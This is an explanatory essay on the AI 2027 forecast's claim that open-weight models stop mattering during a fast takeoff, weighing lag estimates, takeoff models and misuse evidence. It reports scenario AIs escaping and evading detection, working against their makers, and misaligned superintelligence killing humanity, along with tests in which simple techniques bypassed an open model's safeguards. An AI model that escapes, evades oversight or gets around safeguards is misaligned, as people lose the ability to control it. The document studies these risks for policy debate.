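# The claim from AI 2027 that open-weight models become irrelevant in a fast takeoff

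## What Scott Alexander claimed, and the scenario behind it

In 2025 the American blogger Scott Alexander predicted that AI models anyone can download would do little to restrain the owners of the most powerful AI, because the downloadable models would be too far behind. He drew the prediction from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, which he and four others published on April 3 of that year. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a single American company hands its AI research over to its own AI systems. Before the end of 2027 it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

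### Open weights, internal deployment and takeoff

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights or parameters. A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples in spring 2025 were V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 4. In 2025 Alexander called such models "open-source", by analogy with software, though their developers commonly keep the training data and methods private.

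Once a model's weights are released, the developer no longer controls them. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander writes that an open-weight model can belong to its user, free of any company's guidelines, but that anybody can also retrain it to hack, even if its creator taught it to refuse. Having the weights does not give people the means to build the next model. He writes that they can use the AI "but not improve upon it".

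Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of the day. The lag is the time between a leading closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Its length depends on whether one counts models in internal deployment, which labs use for their own work before, or without, releasing them. Kokotajlo and colleagues note in a footnote that DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and must have had something about as good as R1 well before o1's launch.

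Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. A takeoff of about a year or less counts as fast.

### The calendar of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on models that are good at AI research and uses them to build their successors. *AI 2027* measures the effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

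In early 2026 OpenBrain is using a model named Agent-1, which makes its algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast. By January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the pace. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. OpenBrain cites the danger and keeps the model from the public. AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing this decision, because the company also wants to concentrate on its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies.

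The dates of the four milestones below come from the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, and the multipliers come from the official summary of *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
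| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The public sees only part of this, and sees it late. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model it uses itself. In October the scenario splits into two branches, depending on whether a committee votes to keep using Agent-4, a model that seems to be working against its makers. If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and the public gets it only in 2028. If it votes to slow down, superintelligence comes in April 2028.

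The authors have since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. This barely affects Alexander's claim, which depends on how long the takeoff lasts and hardly at all on when it starts. But they also cautioned that the progress they put in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At five times slower, it would take five years, which is longer than any lag Alexander had in mind.

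### Where open weights appear in the story

Open-weight models hardly appear in *AI 2027*. In early 2026, several public models match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. The narrative doesn't return to open-weight models after that. The race ending, which runs to human extinction in 2030, never mentions them. In the slowdown ending, a paragraph on the angry public mood of late 2027 includes the sentence "Activists talk about UBI [universal basic income] and open source".

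Critics have focused on that sentence. Andrew Dickson, in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* (2025), counted it as the only use of the term "open source" and added that the scenario does not mention open models at all. He overlooked the line about early 2026, which uses the term "open-weights". His complaint still holds almost entirely, because the scenario continues for years after that line without giving the open-weight models of 2027 or 2028 any role.

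The line he missed also allows a rough estimate of the lag. A footnote implies that OpenBrain releases Agent-1 about eight months after Agent-0, and the open-weight model catches up with Agent-0 between those releases. The open-weight model is therefore at most about eight months behind the models OpenBrain sells. It is further behind OpenBrain's in-house models, because OpenBrain is already using Agent-1 internally when the open-weight model matches Agent-0. The narrative never gives a figure for that longer lag.

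### "The (ir)relevance of open-source AI"

Alexander gave a figure in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post listing things he had changed his mind about while working on the scenario. He warned at the start that the opinions were only his and "not necessarily endorsed by the rest of the team". The entry on open models, under the heading quoted above, is three short paragraphs long.

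In the scenario, Alexander writes, the leading companies' AIs are a year or two ahead of the best open ones. He did not think this a bold prediction, because he believed it was already true in 2025 and assumed only that the trend would continue. The takeoff also lasts "a year or two", though elsewhere in the post he puts it at about one year, arguing that AI can speed up research on algorithms without waiting for more chips. When the leaders' AIs pass the human level, the open ones are therefore only somewhat better than the best AIs of spring 2025. He concludes that they "aren't an effective check on post-intelligence-explosion superintelligences".

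In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. An open-weight model one year behind would match what OpenBrain had in December 2026, a late version of Agent-1 that could at best double the pace of algorithmic research. A model two years behind would be roughly at the level of late 2025. Neither would have automated even coding, while OpenBrain's AI would be multiplying the pace of algorithmic research by 2,000. Alexander does not define "check", but the natural reading is anything that limits what the holder of the strongest AI can do to everyone else. It is hard to see how a model that far behind could do that.

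Alexander also gives a reason why open models might fall further behind. He expects hacking to be among the first AI skills to frighten governments, because AI was improving especially fast at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek would then come under pressure to hold back releases until they were sure that nobody could trick the models into hacking people. If that were hard to establish, the lag would grow. Alexander presents this only as a possibility, and his conclusion does not depend on it.

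Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, had predicted a year earlier that open models would fall behind, but for a different reason. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, forecast human-level AI by 2027. In the essay on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he granted that the open models of the day were "pretty good", which he attributed to labs having published everything until a couple of years before, including many of the details that made training efficient. Because the leading labs had since stopped, he expected "far more divergence ahead", including between the proprietary frontier and open source models. He thought a few American labs would gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much computing power, or more, unless their secrets leaked immediately. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he also cited a shortage of training text. He wrote that labs were working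 on secret ways around the shortage, that some would succeed before others, and that open source would have "a much harder time competing".

Aschenbrenner's argument requires the gap between open and closed models to widen, while Alexander's requires only that it hold steady and that the takeoff last no longer than the lag. Evidence that the gap has not widened, which Dickson was already citing in 2025, therefore counts against Aschenbrenner's argument but not Alexander's. A shrinking gap would weaken both. By 2026 Alexander wrote that closed models were about six months ahead and had been for several years, which does not fit well with the lead of a year or two that he had called true in 2025.

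### What the claim covers

The passage in Alexander's 2025 post claims only that open-weight models will not restrain whoever has the strongest AI. It does not follow that these models will have no effect on the race between labs and between countries, or that they will not add to the risk of a catastrophe. A model far too weak to restrain a superintelligence might still lead a lab to release earlier, or help somebody make a weapon.

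The story offers some evidence that published weights would matter in the race. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 because competing models, including an open-weight one, have caught up with Agent-0. A larger example is China's theft of Agent-2's weights in February 2027. By August, China's leading company has deployed them and trained them further, and is two months behind OpenBrain, though it is working at half the pace, mainly because it is short of computing power. A rival with large data centres that had downloaded the weights instead of stealing them would be in much the same position. Open weights stay out of the race in *AI 2027* because nobody publishes any that are good enough.

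The wider reading fits the scenario worst on catastrophic risk. Alexander describes the scenario as "agnostic" about whether some early bioterrorist might get a small boost from a marginal model. It rules out only easy access to true superintelligence. One episode in the scenario also counts against the wider reading. Shortly before the release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027, an outside evaluator retrains the model on public data about biological weapons and gets alarmingly effective instructions for amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who had the weights would stand a significant chance of destroying civilization. The public is safe because the model resists jailbreaks and runs on OpenBrain's servers, and an open-weight model would offer neither protection. AI 2027 does not say what happens when an open-weight model becomes that capable.

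In 2026 Alexander called the threat of an AI takeover from open-weight models "limited" and misuse by humans "more troubling", and said he was neutral on whether governments should ban such models. It was Kokotajlo who argued, in a discussion under Dickson's critique, that open-weight models would add little to the danger of catastrophe, because by the time they were capable enough to cause one, superintelligences would be there to stop anyone who misused them. He said twice that he was not confident of this.

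## The argument that open-weight models stop mattering

Alexander's claim and Kokotajlo's comment about catastrophe both depend on the leaders getting from human-level AI to superintelligence before anyone publishes weights of comparable strength. Alexander argued this by comparing the lag with the length of the takeoff. A stronger version of the argument adds that the lag should grow during the takeoff, because the leader's research speeds up before anyone else's does.

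### The lag against the takeoff

With a lag of 12 to 24 months, the best open-weight model is at the level of frontier models from December 2025 to December 2026 when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. If the lag holds steady, superintelligence becomes downloadable between December 2028 and December 2029, one to two years after OpenBrain first has it.

A shorter lag makes the open models much more capable, though still too weak to serve as a check. With the six-month lag that Alexander estimated in 2026, the open-weight model of December 2027 would match what OpenBrain had in June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder and two months before the superhuman AI researcher. That model would be far beyond the AIs of spring 2025, but it would multiply the pace of algorithmic research by between 4 and 25, while OpenBrain's AI multiplied it by 2,000.

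A longer takeoff weakens the argument more. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of policy proposals from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, uses an example in which going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months at full speed. That level is still short of superintelligence. When the leaders reached it, an open-weight model six months behind them would have been able to fully automate coding for a year.

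### Why the gap should widen

A constant lag is a generous assumption if the leader's AI is doing research and the followers' AI is not. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the leader makes overall progress at 5 times the normal rate, followers progress at the normal rate, and the gap starts at 12 months. Each month the leader gains four months of ordinary progress on the followers, so after six months the gap is:

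12 + 6 × (5 − 1) = 36 months of ordinary progress

If the followers manage twice the normal rate, it is:

12 + 6 × (5 − 2) = 30 months of ordinary progress

The second result looks only slightly better, but doubling the followers' normal rate also cuts the time they need to reach the leader's current position from 36 months to 15. Halving the starting gap to six months, with followers still at the normal rate, only cuts it to 30 months. The outcome therefore depends more on whether followers speed up than on how far behind they start.

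In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain passes that fivefold rate, which corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 10, between March and August 2027. A developer one year behind in December 2027 would have a multiplier of about 2 and would make overall progress at about 1.5 times the normal rate, which falls between the two cases above. Six months of much faster research could widen the gap this much without a full intelligence explosion, provided that the followers had no share in the gains.

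### What would keep the followers slow

Followers have relied on the leaders' published research, but the leaders have largely stopped publishing. Universities are unlikely to replace that research. In a passage that Dickson quotes, Aschenbrenner wrote that "basically all of frontier algorithmic progress happens at labs these days" and called academia "surprisingly irrelevant".

Followers also learn from the leaders' products through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the estimate applies to them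 too. Followers can't distil a model that a lab uses only internally. In the 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that labs probably wouldn't release many models during an intelligence explosion because "they'd rather spend those resources exploding faster".

Automated researchers also need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026, partly in older chips that are harder to work with. The scenario's technical supplement on takeoff, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), has OpenBrain running 200,000 copies of an automated researcher on 5% of its computing power. A developer with the same model and a tenth of the chips would run 20,000 copies and a tenth as many experiments.

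Governments might slow the followers further if AI hacking frightens them as Alexander predicted. By 2026 he expected the pressure to come after criminals had used open-weight AI to do billions of dollars of harm. At that point, he predicts in the later Astral Codex Ten post, "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He would be shocked if defenders prevented this, though he thinks they deserve the chance to try. An effective ban would end the followers' releases, but it might come too late to affect a takeoff that lasted only a year.

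### Whether software alone can drive a takeoff

This argument assumes that the leader speeds up. New chips and factories take years, so a one-year takeoff has to come almost entirely from better software. This would be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce the next AI, which then does the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a lab can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that software advances alone could compress years of progress into months or less.

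To estimate the length of the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or additional chips. They then ran a simulation in which the progress multiplier rises gradually between milestones. The table gives their median figures. Their multiplier for the superhuman coder is 5, while the scenario's summary gives 4.

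| Step | Time with humans alone | Progress multiplier during the step | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no time is needed | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

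The forecast packs more than a century of human research into about a year, but it is very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long humans alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. According to a note added in December 2025, the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that month by the same group, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from smaller expected speedups before that point, which would also delay the widening of the gap.

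Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies less on intuition. The paper asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In its model the level of AI technology, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

where R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. Better AI raises R in two ways. It can do a larger share of research tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. Neither can replace the other. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the humans doing the rest hold everything up, however cheap the AI is. If AI can do nearly all the tasks but needs many chips for each, the available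 chips don't go far enough.

An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort yields more than enough improvement to double it again.

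Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, based on growth in the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete. The estimated efficiency return is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's simulations, which accounted for uncertainty in every input, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The 49% includes any self-sustaining acceleration, even one slow enough for open-weight models to keep up, so it is not the probability of a one-year takeoff.

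### Computing power as the limit

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers have to train models to find out whether a new algorithm works, which takes chips and time however clever they are. If a lab suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, most of them would soon be waiting for chips. In Alexander's account of the sceptics' case, smarter researchers might get more out of each chip, but then the explosion could begin only after AI had become smarter than human researchers.

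Alexander replied that the objection was "directionally correct" but that intelligence could still speed up research in many small ways, which would compound. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate these gains. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, while researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. A lab normally divides its chips among several teams because a single team would leave most of them idle while it wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the lab could give all its chips to the most promising project. It could also run smaller experiments, find bugs before starting, and stop failed runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for these gains and settled on a fivefold overall speedup.

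They relied on surveys to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress. In the first, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Supposing that frontier research depends more on chips, they lowered this to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, so their progress would be about 30 × 0.22, or 7 times normal. They raised this figure to account for having more workers, all as good as the best human, and reduced it because copies would share the same blind spots, arriving at 26. A second survey, of five current or former employees of frontier labs, led to 24 after adjustments. Multiplying guesses for separate gains, as they had for the coder,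 gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The two survey-based figures are close, but they rest on answers from very few people, all imagining a situation that nobody has been in.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. The two were strong substitutes in the baseline model, so automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The elasticity was about zero in a second model that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, which would make additional researchers of little use without more chips. Which result applies depends on whether labs can learn what they need from small experiments.

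Tadepalli's 49% does not settle this, because the model counts only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among the possible bottlenecks. Including them would presumably lower the figure. If chips do limit research, that only partly helps open-weight models. The slower takeoff gives the followers more time, but chips also matter more, and the followers have fewer of them.

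### "Ten people on the inside"

In the 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also wrote that a fast takeoff would leave no time for a grassroots campaign or new safety laws. He thought the AI's safety would depend on how much a company's leaders cared, how skilled its alignment team was, and how much its ordinary employees were prepared to "grumble/revolt". National security officials could object too, but he doubted that they would.

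He therefore opposed campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies. He wondered whether more of them should join, but warned that he had not checked this idea with people who knew more. He also saw large gains in outside scrutiny. If labs had to publish their safety cases (their arguments that a system is safe to build or use), the number of people examining their plans would rise "from tens to hundreds".

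### What the authors proposed in 2026

The group's later proposals would let in many more people than that, but without relying on open weights. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments follow Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and put off superintelligence until 2040. Alexander contributed some of the writing but was not a co-author this time.

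Plan A would publish nearly everything about frontier research, including algorithms, code and documentation, but keep the model weights inside secured data centres, according to the supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan*. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would help stop anyone from smuggling the weights out. Outsiders could use the models and buy computing power inside the research centres to run their own experiments. The supplement warns that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects and increase misuse. It calls neither outcome "necessarily fatal", but expects secure weights to become necessary once AI equals top human experts. Kokotajlo also cited misuse in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, saying that if the weights were secure, terrorists could use the models but could not undo their training to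 refuse dangerous requests.

The plan also aims to prevent the widening gap. Limits on the pace of research would slow the leader, and published algorithms would speed up the followers. Rivals in several countries, with AI of similar strength, are meant to keep any one company in check. Open-weight developers would have little part in this, because nobody could release frontier weights under the plan's rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into licensed data centres, where companies would train and host their models under monitoring.

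*How to pace the US frontier* covers what the United States could do alone. It does not address open weights directly, but one of its options could greatly affect their position. American labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training several months earlier, perhaps nine. If open-weight models stayed about six months behind the closed frontier, the best of them would be roughly as capable as any model an American lab could use to speed up its own research.

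## The argument that open-weight models still matter

The further an open-weight model lags behind the strongest AI, the less it can restrain that AI. The gap matters much less to a terrorist, who needs only a model capable enough to help with an attack. Andrew Dickson's critique is mostly about terrorist use, and Kokotajlo answered it in the comments.

### Dickson's objections and Kokotajlo's replies

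Dickson objected first that harm from open models is harder to prevent. Frontier models already showed expert-level skill in virology in 2025, so he asked how the world was supposed to avoid a "supervirus" made with an open model's help in the years before superintelligence. Kokotajlo replied that open-weight models would be too weak before 2028 to do such work on their own, and that few groups wanted to build a supervirus anyway. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that wanted one and lacked only the expertise a model could supply.

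Dickson also pointed to the range of people who would have access. North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but they have armies, skilled hackers and computing power, and they might act rashly if they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. Other users would run AI agents without safeguards or deliberately give them control. Kokotajlo responded to only one of Dickson's examples, the assassination of political leaders by drone. He wrote that an assassin can fly the drone himself, as soldiers do in Ukraine, and that any AI on board would be a tiny image-recognition model. This is a good answer about drones, but it doesn't address the hostile states.

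Dickson's third objection was that a slowdown could make matters worse, because everyone would have "longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman to arrive". The extra wait is only four months in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but it lasts until 2040 in the group's later Plan A, where frontier weights stay in secured data centres. The group evidently thinks that open weights would matter if the takeoff were slow enough.

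Dickson then pressed Kokotajlo on the scenario's later years. In February 2028, in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's Safer-3 produces a plan for making and releasing mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Releasing them would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone can download an equally capable model in February 2029. Dickson asked how a model could be terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next.

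Kokotajlo answered that by 2028 an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence agencies' data, they would probably discover any terrorists building a bioweapon. If some group released mirror life anyway, the superintelligences would know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe while it wrecked the biosphere. A year is already a long time in AI, he wrote, but "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". When Dickson asked for research supporting this, Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's own takeoff forecast. He repeated that he was not confident and invited Dickson to write a counter-scenario.

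The same question applies to AIs that escape human control. OpenBrain's staff fear losing control of their models in 2027, and a year later some users would deliberately remove the controls from an equally capable open model. danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to start improving themselves, and that developers behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them that way. Even if this is right, it rules out only a runaway superintelligence, and an escaped AI could still do plenty of damage by hacking without getting any smarter.

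### What the reply depends on

Kokotajlo's answer depends on superintelligences existing when dangerous open models appear. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AIs better than any human expert, while the economist Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Either estimate leaves a substantial chance that 2028 will end without superintelligences to police open models, and developers may keep releasing them in the meantime.

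The superintelligences must also be willing to help. In the race ending, they are misaligned and kill nearly everyone in 2030, but they would probably still stop terrorists before then because they need the human economy until they have built their own. Kokotajlo thinks they would carry out first strikes on any terrorist groups or companies that seemed a real threat. This part of the reply therefore depends less on alignment than one might expect. A harder requirement is that governments let these AIs watch nearly everybody, including people in countries the American government does not control.

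Timing is the weakest point, because *AI 2027* describes a July 2027 model, Agent-3-mini, whose weights might let terrorists destroy civilization. In the online discussion *Most questionable details in AI 2027*, one reader doubted that a local copy would give terrorists much more control than access through OpenBrain's servers. Others replied that it would, because terrorists could retrain their own copy.

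OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini to the public, so the relevant lag is between public models. The table shows when an open-weight equivalent would appear if that lag stayed constant.

| Lag | Open-weight equal of Agent-3-mini | Compared with superintelligence in the race ending (December 2027) | Compared with superintelligence in the slowdown ending (April 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2027 | 2 months before | 6 months before |
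| 6 months | January 2028 | 1 month after | 3 months before |
| 12 months | July 2028 | 7 months after | 3 months after |
| 24 months | July 2029 | 19 months after | 15 months after |

If open-weight models lag by one to two years, as Alexander assumed in 2025, superintelligence arrives before the dangerous model in both endings. With the six-month lag he estimated in 2026, the order depends on the ending. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of roughly three months that December, which would put the dangerous model first in both endings. The dangerous model would arrive later if the gap widened during the takeoff. But a superintelligence inside one company would not yet protect anyone, and setting up worldwide surveillance would also take time.

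Kokotajlo also defended the claim by saying that perhaps nobody would publish such a model, "given the obvious risks of doing so". This is hard to rely on because of the history of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

### Hacking with a model behind the frontier

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded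 models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have found a similar level of skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from about half a year earlier.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive the update that contains it, and an attacker can learn from the fix in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in an offline test environment, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks against all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days to produce. The attacks would have exposed the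 files on the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's webpage.

The test has limits. Preparing it cost more than $100,000, and spending about the same amount on attacking Google's Chrome produced no working attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. But no provider of the model blocked the work, and the experiment shows that a model months behind the frontier can do something that used to take considerable expertise.

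It is less clear whether criminals are doing much with this ability. In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. "Black October" followed, with a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software and more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote on October 30 that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

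Lambert expects an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software, and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word for it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the webpage. A surge in disclosures is also ambiguous evidence, since defenders find and report flaws too. The record up to then fits expensive disruption better than catastrophe. It is weak evidence about biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo's question about the ten groups remains open.

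### The lag as time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, assumes there are enough bad actors to make attempted attacks very likely. But her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against trying to keep dangerous models from them indefinitely. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

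She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to suspect everyone with a big plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

Toner would use the lag as an "adaptation buffer". Frontier models show what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and society can prepare before open models catch up. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Delaying open releases would give society more time, as would forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already set out the general approach, which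 is to reduce the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent.

Defenders had such a buffer for about four months, from April to August, between Mythos and GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. They did a lot of useful work in that time, but the Firefox results show that they didn't finish it.

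Some adaptations take far longer than the months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Replacing encryption across the world's computers, for example, takes years. In December 2026, after advances in breaking codes, the American government and several large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that such discoveries by AI could have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead.

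Toner admits the approach may fail if AI advances very quickly. If several new threats arrived within less than a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also doesn't think the approach would do much about AI takeover. *AI 2027* describes almost exactly the situation she fears. Kokotajlo would probably reply that superintelligence would do the adapting, much as he told Dickson. That might work for software, which an AI can repair as fast as it can think, but factories still have to make the vaccines and protective equipment.

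### Whether the second-best AI could defend people

Kokotajlo's protection against terrorists requires one company and one government to run AIs with enormous surveillance powers. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries more about those AIs, or whoever controls them, than about terrorists. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everybody else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can surely put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

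He applies this to the engineered diseases that kill humanity in the race ending. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Multiplied together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An engineered disease might still spread. But an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to partly fail, so the defences would not have to be perfect.

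For computer security, he expects defenders to win in the long run if they have good tools. An attacker who is the only one with a superintelligent bug finder will find plenty of bugs, but if such tools are widely available, developers can find the bugs before releasing the software. Against manipulation, he wants people to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. It could be "slightly less" superintelligent than the AI trying to persuade them and still expose its tricks.

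A rival company's closed model could do much of this, so Buterin's argument is only partly about open weights. Open weights matter most for the AI that defends an individual, since a company that hosts someone's AI can alter it or switch it off. He concludes that hostility to open-weight AI becomes riskier, because defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of all the others. He does not think this justifies speeding up frontier AI, even with open weights, and he calls his arguments speculative.

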